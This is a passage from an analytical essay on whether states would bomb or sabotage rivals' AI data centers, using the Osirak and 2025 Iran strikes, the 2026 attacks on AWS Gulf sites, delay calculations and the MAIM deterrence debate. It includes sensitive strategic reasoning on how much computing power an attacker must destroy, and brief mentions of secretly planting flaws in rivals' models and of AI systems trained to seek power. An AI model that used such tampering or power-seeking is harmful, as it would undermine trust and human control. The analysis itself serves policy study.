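France supplied Iraq with the Osirak research reactor, which international inspectors monitored. Iranian jets damaged it slightly in 1980, soon after Iraq invaded Iran. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed it, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that if his government had stood by, Saddam Hussein would have produced several bombs and used them to destroy Israel.

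Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor was preventive, because Iraq had no bomb and was not about to have one. Betts doubts that Iraq had by then come close to developing plants for extracting plutonium or enriching uranium, which a weapons program needs far more than it needs a reactor.

Reiter goes further and argues that Osirak could hardly have contributed to a bomb. The reactor was poorly designed for producing plutonium, and the fuel France planned to supply was also badly suited to it. Iraq would have had to divert material in front of inspectors and French technicians, who would probably have noticed, and France could then have stopped supplying fuel. Several scientists from Iraq's weapons program later said much the same, and one called the idea of making plutonium for a bomb there "delusional".

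If so, the raid cannot have delayed an Iraqi bomb by much, and it may have brought one closer. After the attack, Saddam released the physicist Jafar Jafar from prison and put him in charge of building a weapon quickly. Saddam also increased the program's staff and funding more than fifteenfold. Within a decade Iraq had learned to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb.

The raid's defenders point out that Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The attack also affected the Iraqi program indirectly. Fuhrmann and Kreps note that France, which had been a critical supplier, refused to help afterward. They found that some past attacks hindered the target's ability to build a bomb.

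The argument depends on what Saddam would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. He had wanted a bomb before 1981, and Iraq's long war with Iran could have led him to spend more anyway. The growth of the effort after the raid therefore does not prove that the raid caused it. Betts concludes that it is hard to tell whether the raid slowed the program or spurred it.

There is better evidence that the raid drove the program into hiding, making it harder for others to detect later. Reiter writes that Saddam ordered a network of secret installations and consulted the Soviet KGB about how to make them survive an attack. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies launched nearly 1,000 air and missile attacks on Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical facilities. The attackers generally hit what they aimed at, but they did not know where much of the program was. An official American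 review found that the campaign had hit "only a tiny fraction of the nuclear targets".

Israel may still have acted rationally on what it believed in 1981. Its leaders could not know how well French technicians would resist pressure from Saddam, and a mistake could have been fatal to the country. A government would face the same uncertainty about how long inspectors would be allowed to stay at a rival's licensed data center.

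### Iran's short breakout time

Fuhrmann and Kreps applied their findings to Iran in 2012. They judged an attack less likely than news coverage implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war against Iran. They also expected an attack to achieve little, because Iran had spread its nuclear program over many sites, might have hidden others, and had the scientists to rebuild.

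Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and nine days later the United States joined in by bombing the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The forecast that Israel would not attack was wrong, but the reasoning behind it holds up better, because Iran and Israel had attacked each other directly in April and October 2024 and so now had the history of open fighting that they lacked in 2012.

Iran's breakout time had been very short for much longer than that. The 2015 nuclear deal had aimed to keep it at about a year. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran could produce enough material for one bomb in about 12 days. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that this would probably take less than a week. With so little time, other governments could hardly have counted on detecting a breakout and agreeing on a response before it was complete.

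The warning margin was already negative in 2023, but no attack came that year, so a negative margin was not enough to cause one. The main change before the attack was that Israel could expect smaller losses if it struck. It had destroyed much of Iran's air defense in October 2024 and had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had counted on to retaliate. Israel already had a reason to attack because the breakout time was short, and these military changes seem to have given it the opportunity.

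The inspectors' findings did not settle whether Iran was building a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about nine or ten bombs if enriched further. The day before Israel attacked, the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors. But the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said it had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon, and American intelligence had judged in March that Iran was not building one.

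Israel called its attack preemptive. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran could have a bomb within a year, perhaps within months. His estimate was for a finished bomb, whereas the American estimate of under a week covered only the uranium for one. Outside agencies saw great capacity in Iran but no decision to use it, so the attack looks preventive rather than preemptive by the definitions used here.

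A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the attack had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was one to two years. After the attack, Iran suspended its cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer confirm where the enriched uranium was. The attack probably lengthened Iran's breakout time but made it harder to measure. The 2025 bombing did not settle the dispute, and the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in 2026.

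Something similar could happen under an AI agreement. A country might be able to break out faster than its rivals could respond for years without anyone attacking. That would not show the agreement was stable, because a war elsewhere or a new weapon could suddenly make the consequences of an attack seem tolerable. Leaders could then cite the short breakout time to justify it.

### Why nuclear-armed rivals are different

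Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel or the United States attacked their programs. Attackers choose targets they expect to be able to attack without serious consequences, so these cases are not a representative sample. Applying the rate of attacks on programs like Iraq's to the United States and China would therefore be a mistake.

There are few known cases involving nuclear-armed targets. Fuhrmann shows that governments have considered preventive strikes on such targets several times, although the political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought these strikes were "hard to imagine". In the 1950s, senior Americans, including a secretary of the Navy, called for an attack on the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear facilities during the two countries' border conflict in 1969. Libya wanted to bomb Israel's Dimona site after the Osirak raid,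 but Iraq and the Soviet Union showed little interest in helping.

Only one of Fuhrmann's cases led to an attack. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War, and they landed far from it. Iraq was already under heavy bombardment and had less to lose than a government at peace. Israel's nuclear weapons did not prevent the launch, which suggests that nuclear deterrence is not absolute once a war has started.

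The small number of cases limits what anyone can conclude from the two superpowers' restraint. If there was a 50 percent chance of an attack each time a superpower seriously considered attacking a nuclear-armed rival, two such episodes would still pass without an attack one time in four. The true chance of an attack was probably much lower than 50 percent, since both governments had strong reasons to hold back, but two cases are too few to establish that.

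The strikes on nuclear facilities that the superpowers considered might at least have reduced a rival's ability to retaliate, but an attack on data centers would leave all the rival's missiles and submarines in place. That should make an American or Chinese government more cautious than the Soviet leaders were in 1969, when China had only a small arsenal.

A government might still persuade itself that its rival would never start a nuclear war over an attack on data centers. The attacker could see a strike as limited if it killed few people and left the rival's weapons alone. But the rival might see the loss of its only chance to keep up in AI as a threat to its survival. None of the nuclear cases shows how leaders would behave when they disagreed this much about the importance of what had been attacked.

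### AI exercises

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* describes Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that puts people in situations that have not yet happened. Teams act as governments and AI companies while the technology advances. Facilitators ran 43 games over four years and saw races repeatedly destabilize the simulated world.

Forty-three games is a large number for this kind of exercise, but the lessons come from the facilitators' experience of running them, not from a controlled comparison. The facilitators also decided, within the rules, the results of the teams' choices. If the rules make races dangerous, a bad outcome from racing partly reflects those rules. Most of the games also took place before AI systems could do a significant share of AI research, so the players had to imagine conditions that governments are now beginning to see.

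RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises examined decisions in Washington more directly. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of these exercises built around a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants had to recommend how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had to act, which in turn depended on what each of them understood AGI to be.

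Participants who believed that the first country to get AGI would have an advantage over later ones wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. This is what the models of racing and preventive attack would predict. A government that believes it has only weeks may also skip the procedures that let skeptical officials question whether the intelligence is right, a danger the models leave out.

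However, the result does not show that a belief in first-mover advantage causes aggression, because people with hawkish views may be more likely both to see AGI as a prize and to recommend force. Participants were also advising only one government, so their answers are better evidence of how American experts think than of how Beijing would react to Washington's response.

Players' choices in an exercise are weak evidence of how likely a real attack is. Players face no real losses and may prefer an interesting decision to a cautious one. Real leaders have to satisfy allies, voters and generals, and can often postpone a decision. These differences don't all bias the results in the same direction. Players may be too willing to bomb a data center, but they also don't feel the fear that might drive a president to do it.

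Small samples make frequencies even less useful. If ten independent teams played the same crisis and none attacked, the true chance of an attack in each game could still be as high as 26 percent, because at that rate all ten games would pass without an attack about one time in 20. Ten groups drawn from the same Washington think tanks and reading the same scenario may provide much less evidence than ten independent teams.

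Exercises are better suited to finding out which beliefs and facts move people toward force. An organizer could randomly assign half the teams a rival with a breakout time of two months and the other half a rival with a breakout time of two years, and keep everything else the same. If the teams facing the shorter time attacked or raced more often, the difference would be evidence about the effect of breakout time, though neither group's rate of attack would be a forecast.

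## Could an attack on data centers stop a breakout?

A government has little reason to bomb a rival's data centers if it expects the rival to finish its AI system on time anyway. Even a successful attack would probably only delay the system, so the incentive to attack depends on how long the delay would last and what the attacker could do in that time. There is no known attack on a national AI project. The closest case is a series of Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in 2026, which caused outages lasting months but hit a very different kind of target.

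### How much time would an attack buy?

Imagine a state whose training run needs four months on all its chips. An attack on the first day removes 70 percent of its computing power. The remaining 30 percent can still do the work, but more slowly:

*4 months / 0.30 = about 13 months*

The attack buys a little over nine months, provided that the project loses nothing else. The delay grows much faster than the damage:

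| Share of computing power destroyed | Length of the run | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.7 months | 1.7 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 4 months |
| 70% | 13.3 months | 9.3 months |
| 90% | 40 months | 36 months |

The length of the delay therefore depends heavily on what the attacker misses. If a government expects to leave 10 percent of the chips working but overlooks a site and leaves 20 percent, the delay is 16 months instead of 36.

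The state would also try to restore its lost capacity. If it replaced all of it after six months, the run would take about eight months instead of 13. Taking chips from civilian services might be quicker. If that restored the project to 70 percent of its original capacity within days, the run would take less than six months. But the surviving chips might be in several places with slow connections between them. If they worked at half their normal efficiency and the state could not replace the lost ones, the run would take more than two years.

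Data centers hold mostly machines, so most of the project's engineers would probably survive and could resume work elsewhere. They would also have saved copies of the partly trained model. If the attack came three months into the run and they had one copy in a safe place, the remaining month of work would take 3.3 months on the reduced stock of chips, and the run would finish in month 6. If every copy was lost, they would have to start again and would finish in month 16, ten months later.

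Because the rival's saved work survives an attack, a later attack delays the rival less. In the example from the first section, other states needed three months to detect a breakout and six more to respond, so they would be ready in month 9. If they attacked in month 3, once they were confident that a breakout was under way, the rival would still finish in month 6. To delay the rival past month 9, they would have to attack within about the first eight weeks, a month before they had that confidence. But if they attacked long before a breakout, the rival would have time to replace what it lost.

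These figures also assume that a dangerous system needs a large training run. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a little further training on an existing model might be enough, and that other countries could find this very hard to notice or prevent. If that training needs only a tenth of the state's chips, an attack that destroys 70 percent of them might not delay it at all. The state would still have fewer chips to run the finished system on, which could limit how much work the system did.

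### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, early in the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone struck near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting. Banking, payments and delivery apps had outages across the region, according to Kahn's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, considered this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

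AWS repeatedly raised its estimate of the repair time. It first expected full restoration to take at least a day, according to Morocco World News. Within two days of the strikes it warned of a "prolonged" recovery, as Bloomberg reported in *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). At the end of April it expected restoration to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026).

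In mid-September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones, each a cluster of one or more data centers. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that the Bahrain region went completely offline in April, when a second zone there failed. In late October, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that service was still down in Bahrain and parts of the UAE. The long outage followed repeated attacks, and the continuing war also made it harder to bring in heavy equipment for repairs.

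Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site deliberately, to identify how such centers supported enemy military and intelligence activities. AWS declined to comment on the claim. The US military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence work, but Kahn found no public information on whether the strikes had affected that use.

A government that attacked a rival's data centers would need better evidence than its own military's first account to judge whether the rival's project was out of action. In April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai and "destroyed" Amazon's in Bahrain, according to IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*. A few months later, they claimed to have "attacked and destroyed" the central infrastructure of Amazon's Bahrain data center, as w.media reported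 in *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*. AWS's public updates did not confirm the later strike.

### Why a cloud outage is weak evidence

The Gulf strikes disabled particular buildings for a long time, but many customers recovered much sooner. AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions, and most did so before its Bahrain region went offline in April, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Careem, a Middle Eastern app company, moved its services overnight and reported a full recovery the next day. A national AI project with spare chips elsewhere might also resume work long before anyone repaired the original building.

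Some of the computers may have survived as well. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* describes an internal AWS document obtained by Business Insider. According to the document, 14 racks (the cabinets that hold the computers) were out of operation and five more were affected in the Dubai building that took a direct hit. Large data centers have many times that number. If the count is complete, the damage was mostly to the building and its power and cooling, and a project in a hurry might have moved the working machines elsewhere.

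A government could also protect a national project better than Amazon protected its cloud. It could install air defenses, give the project priority for chips and electricity, and store copies of the model far away. But a large training run is harder to move than a delivery app because thousands of chips have to work together, so Careem's quick recovery does not show that an AI project could recover as easily.

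As with the attacks on nuclear programs, the countries hit had no nuclear weapons, and Iran was already at war. Its decision is weak evidence of whether China or the United States would bomb the other's data centers.

### Would sabotage fail or only delay?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the AI policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a government could count on stopping a rival's project. The rival could rebuild its data centers or move the training to other ones. It could also spread the work over many sites, so that no single strike mattered much, or put its most important computers underground. Nobody has tested an attack of this kind, whereas nuclear weapons are almost certain to cause devastation. A government might risk a war and delay the rival by only a few weeks.

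In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that projects are much more vulnerable than that. They say frontier data centers are too large and produce too much heat to put underground easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. They think protecting a project against all this would take so much time and effort that it would fall behind its competitors. Hendrycks also helped write the MAIM proposal, which relies on the threat of sabotage.

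The UAE's response to the Iranian strikes partly supports each side. It had planned a single 10-square-mile AI campus in Abu Dhabi, using up to 5 gigawatts of power. Officials now expect to spread most of it across the country and are considering underground buildings and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. But the first gigawatt, already under construction, will probably stay where it is with some added protection. The plans are not final, and G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is progressing as planned. Governments can apparently make AI harder to destroy when they design new sites, but they can do much less for existing ones, which are the sites that would matter in a sudden crisis.

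Delaney looked separately at what would have to be true for sabotage to hold back a leading country. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and gives his own estimate for each condition, assuming the ones before it hold:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence (about 70 percent).
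- China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of about 25 percent. The first two alone give 42 percent, so Delaney thinks a six-month delay is less likely than not, even before considering how Washington would react. His 60 percent for the second condition covers both whether China would dare to attack and whether the attack would work, so it is not an estimate of how well a planned attack would work.

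To delay the four-month run above by six months, the attacker would have to destroy 60 percent of the computing power on the first day, or 75 percent if it waited until the run was half finished. These figures apply if the state has saved its work and cannot replace the destroyed chips in time.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent advanced AI development altogether, reaches a similar conclusion about delay in *Refining MAIM* (2025). The essay's author had taken part in tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects in secret. This slowed both sides, but the author had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development in any game. The author acknowledges that this is a small sample.

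The prospect of a delay can still tempt a frightened government to attack. If its warning margin is minus five months, its response would finish five months too late, so an attack would have to delay the rival by at least that long. The government would also need a use for the extra time, such as restarting its own program or negotiating a new agreement. The rival would probably spend the same months rebuilding and have less reason than before to accept any limit.

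### Cyberattacks and missiles

Cyber sabotage is easier to deny than a missile strike, but it may achieve much less. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. If a cyberattack disabled the same share of a state's AI chips, a four-month training run would take about two weeks longer. Different organizations use different kinds of AI hardware, which makes it harder to disable it all at once. Operators who noticed an attack could also switch off the power. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier copy if something goes wrong.

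Secretly tampering with models might do more damage than breaking machines. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim to have, and leave the United States unable to trust them for military use. But China might not know whether the tampering had worked, and a government that can't tell how much time it has gained may feel pressure to attack again.

A missile strike damages the buildings it hits more reliably, but the attacker still has to find and reach most of the sites, and would have trouble hiding its responsibility. Hendrycks and Khoja say attribution doesn't matter, since sabotage sets a project back whoever carried it out. They are right about the delay, but attribution matters in the crisis that follows, when the victim has to decide whom to blame and may choose the wrong country.

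Cyberattacks are already common between rival states, whereas an open strike on a rival's civilian AI sites would go far beyond current practice. Delaney adds that China does not seem to have long-range missiles that the United States could recognize as non-nuclear in flight, so a Chinese missile strike on data centers could look like the start of a nuclear war. Cyberattacks also risk escalation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

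A cautious government would begin with cyberattacks and use missiles only if those failed. If the breakout time is short, this order makes a missile strike less effective. In the four-month run, each month spent on unsuccessful cyberattacks shortens the delay a later strike could achieve by more than two months. The government would have to choose between starting with missiles, the more dangerous option, and risking that a later strike comes too late.

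A state would find it easier to attack data centers if it were already at war, as the attackers were in most past attacks on nuclear facilities. Delaney thinks attacks on American AI sites would seem less outlandish if fighting had broken out over Taiwan. The danger of an attack is therefore greatest when a breakout and a military crisis coincide.

### Easy to inspect, easy to destroy

How well an attack would work also depends on where a compute cap leaves the chips. Plan A's inspected data centers, for instance, would also be easy targets. Here is how an attack on seven equally large sites would affect a state that divides its chips among ten sites or a hundred:

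| | 10 sites | 100 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that inspectors have to watch | 10 | 100 |
| Share of chips lost if an attacker destroys seven sites | 70% | 7% |
| Length of a four-month run afterward | about 13 months | about 4.3 months |

With ten sites, other states can monitor the chips cheaply, and an attack could delay a breakout by most of a year. That may discourage the owner from breaking out, but it also means a frightened rival can expect an attack to work. With a hundred sites, an attack on seven would gain almost no time, so rivals have less reason to attack. But inspectors have ten times as many places to watch and can more easily miss cheating at one of them.

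A state could spread its chips across a hundred sites without hiding them, by declaring every site and letting inspectors in. This would cost more but keep most of the benefits of both dispersal and inspection. Dispersal might even lengthen the breakout time, since chips train a large model most efficiently when fast connections link them. Wildeford and Delaney expect training to become less dependent on central sites. If it does, dispersal would still make the chips hard to destroy, but it would no longer slow a breakout.

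An attack on declared sites also works best against a state that has declared everything. If a state had 20,000 declared chips and 10,000 hidden ones, destroying every declared site would leave it a third of its computing power. A run that needed four months on all 30,000 chips would then take a year. A state that had declared all its chips would have none left. A government that fears an attack therefore has a reason to hide some chips, even if it has no plan to break out.

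Burying or fortifying the declared sites would protect an honest state without hiding anything from inspectors. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid this if others could see it as a drastic escalation, because a project that is safe from sabotage is harder to stop. The fortifications would also protect an illegal training run from a justified attack.

A rival's reliance on a few sites could also help a government that wanted to break out itself. The government could destroy seven of its rival's ten sites and then begin its own four-month run, while the rival would need 13 months to do the same work with its remaining three. A threat to match any breakout therefore deters only if enough chips would survive such an attack to carry out the threat.

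## Can threats of sabotage keep rivals from racing?

Even an attack that would only delay a rival's AI system could be worth threatening if the threat persuaded the rival not to start building. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on this deterrent effect. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed MAIM in early 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Delaney separates the paper's forecast from its advice, and a reader can accept the forecast without accepting the advice. The paper predicts that great powers will sabotage a rival that gets close to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts this as a policy. It advises governments to make the danger as predictable as they can, since it will exist anyway.

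### What Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose

The paper argues that a state that alone controlled superintelligence might quickly develop weapons that overwhelmed its rivals, perhaps even their nuclear forces. Rivals could not rely on a promise to use the system peacefully, and they would also be in danger if the state lost control of it. Because their survival would be at risk either way, it predicts that they would disable the project before it was finished.

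Rivals would most fear what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out all the research needed to build better AI systems. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this the most likely route to dominance because it might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close.

The responses range from spying to war. A government might first steal information about the project, then secretly spoil its training runs, then openly attack its computers. It could next physically attack data centers and power supplies, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's list of possible actions also includes assassinating leading researchers and exploding a nuclear weapon high above the United States to disable electronics across the country. He considers the extreme options much less likely than cyberattacks.

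The paper recommends ways to keep these threats from starting a war by accident. Governments would agree on an escalation ladder, a series of responses ordered from mild to severe, so that a rival could back down before the worst. They would also discuss which activities they considered intolerable. Companies would build data centers far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections would help governments tell a dangerous project from a data center that only serves customers.

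Under MAIM, AI development could continue as long as nobody made a bid for dominance, and the same paper urges the United States to stay competitive in AI and to keep advanced chips away from dangerous groups. The threat of sabotage applies to the last stage of the race, whereas a compute cap would stop the race much earlier.

### Denial and punishment

Deterrence by punishment threatens to make a rival regret an action even if it succeeds, while deterrence by denial convinces the rival that the action will fail. Mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff that gave MAIM its name, works by punishment, because a country that destroyed its enemy's cities would lose its own. MAIM works mainly by denial, since the saboteur tries to stop the rival's AI system from ever being ready.

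Timing matters far more for sabotage than for nuclear retaliation. A submarine crew can retaliate a week after a nuclear attack and the punishment is just as severe, but sabotage a week after a rival finishes a decisive system may achieve nothing, because the system could protect its owner. The RAND researcher Michael Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state that can finish before anyone hits it has a kind of veto over the other side's threat.

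An escalation ladder also takes time to climb. Suppose a government detects a breakout three months after it starts, then spends two weeks on warnings, two months on covert sabotage and one month on open cyberattacks before it considers missiles. By then, the breakout has been under way for six and a half months. If the breakout takes 12 months, the rival has had several chances to stop and five and a half months remain. If it takes four months, the government has only one month after detection, enough for the warnings and two weeks of covert sabotage. Successful sabotage might give it more time, but it could not count on that. A government that expected a short breakout would be tempted to skip the steps meant to make the ladder safe.

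Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals plenty of time. That range is too wide to show whether rivals would have enough time. In Gan's scenario, the last half of the progress to AI that outperforms human scientists takes about three months, the same as the detection time assumed here. Delaney suggests that sabotage makes sense only in a middle range of speeds, because China may notice very fast progress too late, but can keep up with slow progress and so has less reason to attack.

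David Abecassis notes in his MIRI essay on MAIM that strategists often consider denial more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate. His standard example is arming an ally so that an invasion would fail. But those weapons are used only if someone invades, whereas denial under MAIM means attacking equipment on a rival's soil. That carries much of the provocation of an attack and still has denial's timing problem.

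Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear program. The comparison is less reassuring than they may intend, since the 2025 bombing of Iran looked preventive by the definitions used here. Under MAIM, too, a state might attack a project long before it threatened anybody, because it could be too late to act once the threat was imminent.

### Seeing what a rival is doing

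A government that threatens to stop a rival's project in time must know how far the project has got. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could know this. They can count chips and data centers, but a new algorithm or a more efficient way to learn from data may matter as much, and satellite photographs show neither. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

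Arnold adds that at least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, some at several sites, and that a breakthrough at any of them could come faster than intelligence agencies could interpret it. Spies who learn how advanced a model is may also learn how to copy it, so each government has reason to tighten secrecy or spread false information that makes its program look weaker.

In their reply of September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could cause a war, but they say that risk exists in any race to superintelligence. They argue that frightened governments would spy on each other and plan attacks even if nobody had written about MAIM, and that MAIM at least gives those governments a reason to negotiate inspections.

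Abecassis argues that using the threat of sabotage to make a rival accept inspectors is circular, because a government needs inspectors to know when to carry out the threat. It could avoid this problem by threatening something it can already see, such as ordinary data centers or targets unrelated to AI. But that would amount to blackmail, which states have reasons to resist, and he knows of no precedent for it.

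Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM did not create governments' uncertainty about rivals' AI projects. But a government that has promised to act before a project is complete may have to decide with whatever information it has, whereas one that plans to retaliate only after suffering harm can wait for better information.

### No clear line to cross

Critics consider MAIM's most serious flaw to be that AI development has no obvious equivalent to a nuclear attack, which nobody could miss. Hendrycks suggests drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research. Abecassis replies that this is about the latest point at which a government could react. Activity just below that line, such as AI that writes software by itself, would be permitted but might be only a short breakout away from a decisive weapon.

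A rival could also approach the line in small steps. If it enlarged its biggest training run by 10 percent every month, no single increase would seem worth a war, but after two years the run would be nearly ten times as large. A rival could even approach the line unintentionally. Training a model to write better code usually makes it more useful for AI research too, and further training can add abilities after the safety tests are over. Developers have trouble predicting these gains, and a foreign government would have to judge them from a distance.

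Hendrycks and Khoja think a threat can deter rivals without specifying exactly what would trigger it. Rivals do not know how destructive a cyberattack would have to be before the United States answered it with nuclear weapons, but they seem unwilling to test this. Laws also restrain people despite using vague words such as "reasonable". Governments could begin with a vague warning and refine it in talks. If the talks failed, a small act of sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far. Delaney gives a similar example from Europe. Russia does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but it would probably fly more aggressively if it knew that no NATO country would ever do so.

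These examples show that a vague threat can work, but they concern events that both sides would recognize. Nobody would dispute that half a country had lost power after a cyberattack, but two governments could honestly disagree about whether a laboratory in which AI does most of the research has begun a recursion. A vague threat is also more useful when the side making it can wait to see how bad things get, and MAIM leaves little time for that.

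Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Governments can monitor both more easily, and would have more time to respond. But they would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, or at least wait longer for them.

### Would a nuclear power carry out the threat?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary, responded to the proposal within weeks. Mazarr's later essay repeats several of its objections, including that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A leader who knew this might doubt that the other side would start a nuclear war over a project that had not yet hurt anyone.

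Hendrycks and Khoja consider frontier projects vulnerable to sabotage, partly because security at most laboratories is lax. The RAND commentary called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this better describes a state seeking total dominance, and that its rivals would be defending themselves. Norms can also change. In 1930, the idea that states could keep peace by threatening to destroy each other's cities would have sounded absurd.

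Their reply is most convincing about the milder steps of escalation. Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks when tensions are low, and need little persuasion to do the same to AI laboratories. But that doesn't make the threat of a missile strike believable. China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, as Delaney notes, so Washington might take the next one for a bluff. China could show it was serious by escalating gradually, but that takes time.

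The target can also make threats. Delaney lists a public American promise of severe retaliation as one way to defeat Chinese sabotage. If Beijing promised sabotage and Washington promised retaliation, both would find it harder to back down in a crisis, even if each had made its promise to prevent a crisis.

### A prize too large to give up

A government might believe the threat and still race if it wanted superintelligence badly enough. Let V be the value it places on finishing the system, C the cost of the project, and p the chance that sabotage stops it. Staying out of the race has a value of zero.

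*value of racing = (1 − p) × V − C*

If V is 100 and C is 50, the government stays out of the race once sabotage works more than 50 percent of the time. If V is 1,000, sabotage must work more than 95 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any large prize. Abecassis doubts that sabotage could come close to being that reliable. With V at 1,000, a saboteur who could stop the project 60 percent of the time would have to threaten additional harm worth 350 to make racing unattractive, and could do so only by attacking other things the racing government values. That would be deterrence by punishment rather than by denial, and it would carry a greater risk of a wider war.

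Rehman and colleagues make the related point that a threatened state loses its project whether it obeys or refuses and is attacked. By refusing, it risks little more than the money it spends in the meantime, and it might keep its project.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that will not stop racing. If rivals threaten the riskiest methods most, the state may choose safer ones. Suppose a recursion would be worth 1,000 to the state and a slower method 400. Without threats, the state would choose the recursion. If rivals would stop the recursion 80 percent of the time and the slower method only 20 percent, the recursion would be worth 200 on average and the slower method 320, so the state would switch. The state's efforts to protect its project against attack would also warn rivals about its intentions.

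This reply is useful for a compute cap, although a state could still break out more slowly. If threats push it toward a method that takes a year instead of four months, other states have eight more months to respond.

Abecassis also acknowledges that governments often dislike large gambles. A leader might give up a project with a high chance of failure even when the formula favors it. But a leader who expected a rival to win otherwise might accept a risk that would normally be unthinkable. The formula understates this incentive because it sets the value of staying out at zero. If staying out means domination by someone else, its value is far below zero, and racing looks better at every level of p than the formula implies.

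### When only missiles are left

Much of the case for MAIM as a controlled form of pressure depends on cyberattacks and covert sabotage, which governments can use without starting a war. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions how long these options will remain available. A well-funded national project could use large numbers of AI systems to find and repair its own security flaws, and better surveillance would make it harder to get a saboteur inside. The paper also notes that few cyberattacks have done severe damage, even in recent wars. If the milder options stopped working, a government that still wanted to deter its rivals could only threaten missile strikes.

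So better security, which protects a model from thieves and terrorists, can make MAIM more dangerous. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might want projects to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see into them and disable them without explosives. Few governments would accept this for their most valuable technology, because a rival with enough access to sabotage a model might copy it instead.

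Deterrence may also weaken over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms, better chips and training spread over many sites to reduce the need for large data centers, until there is no obvious target. Deterrence also depends on leaders sharing certain beliefs about AI. A government that does not regard advanced AI as decisive may not understand why its rival is threatening war over a training run, and could keep building without realizing how close it is to being attacked.

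They do not reject deterrence altogether. An unrestrained race also increases the risk of nuclear war, and they could not determine whether it was more dangerous than deterrence. A few years of delay might give researchers time to make AI safer, although states competing under constant threat might train their systems to seek power over rivals.

### Fewer races, more strikes?

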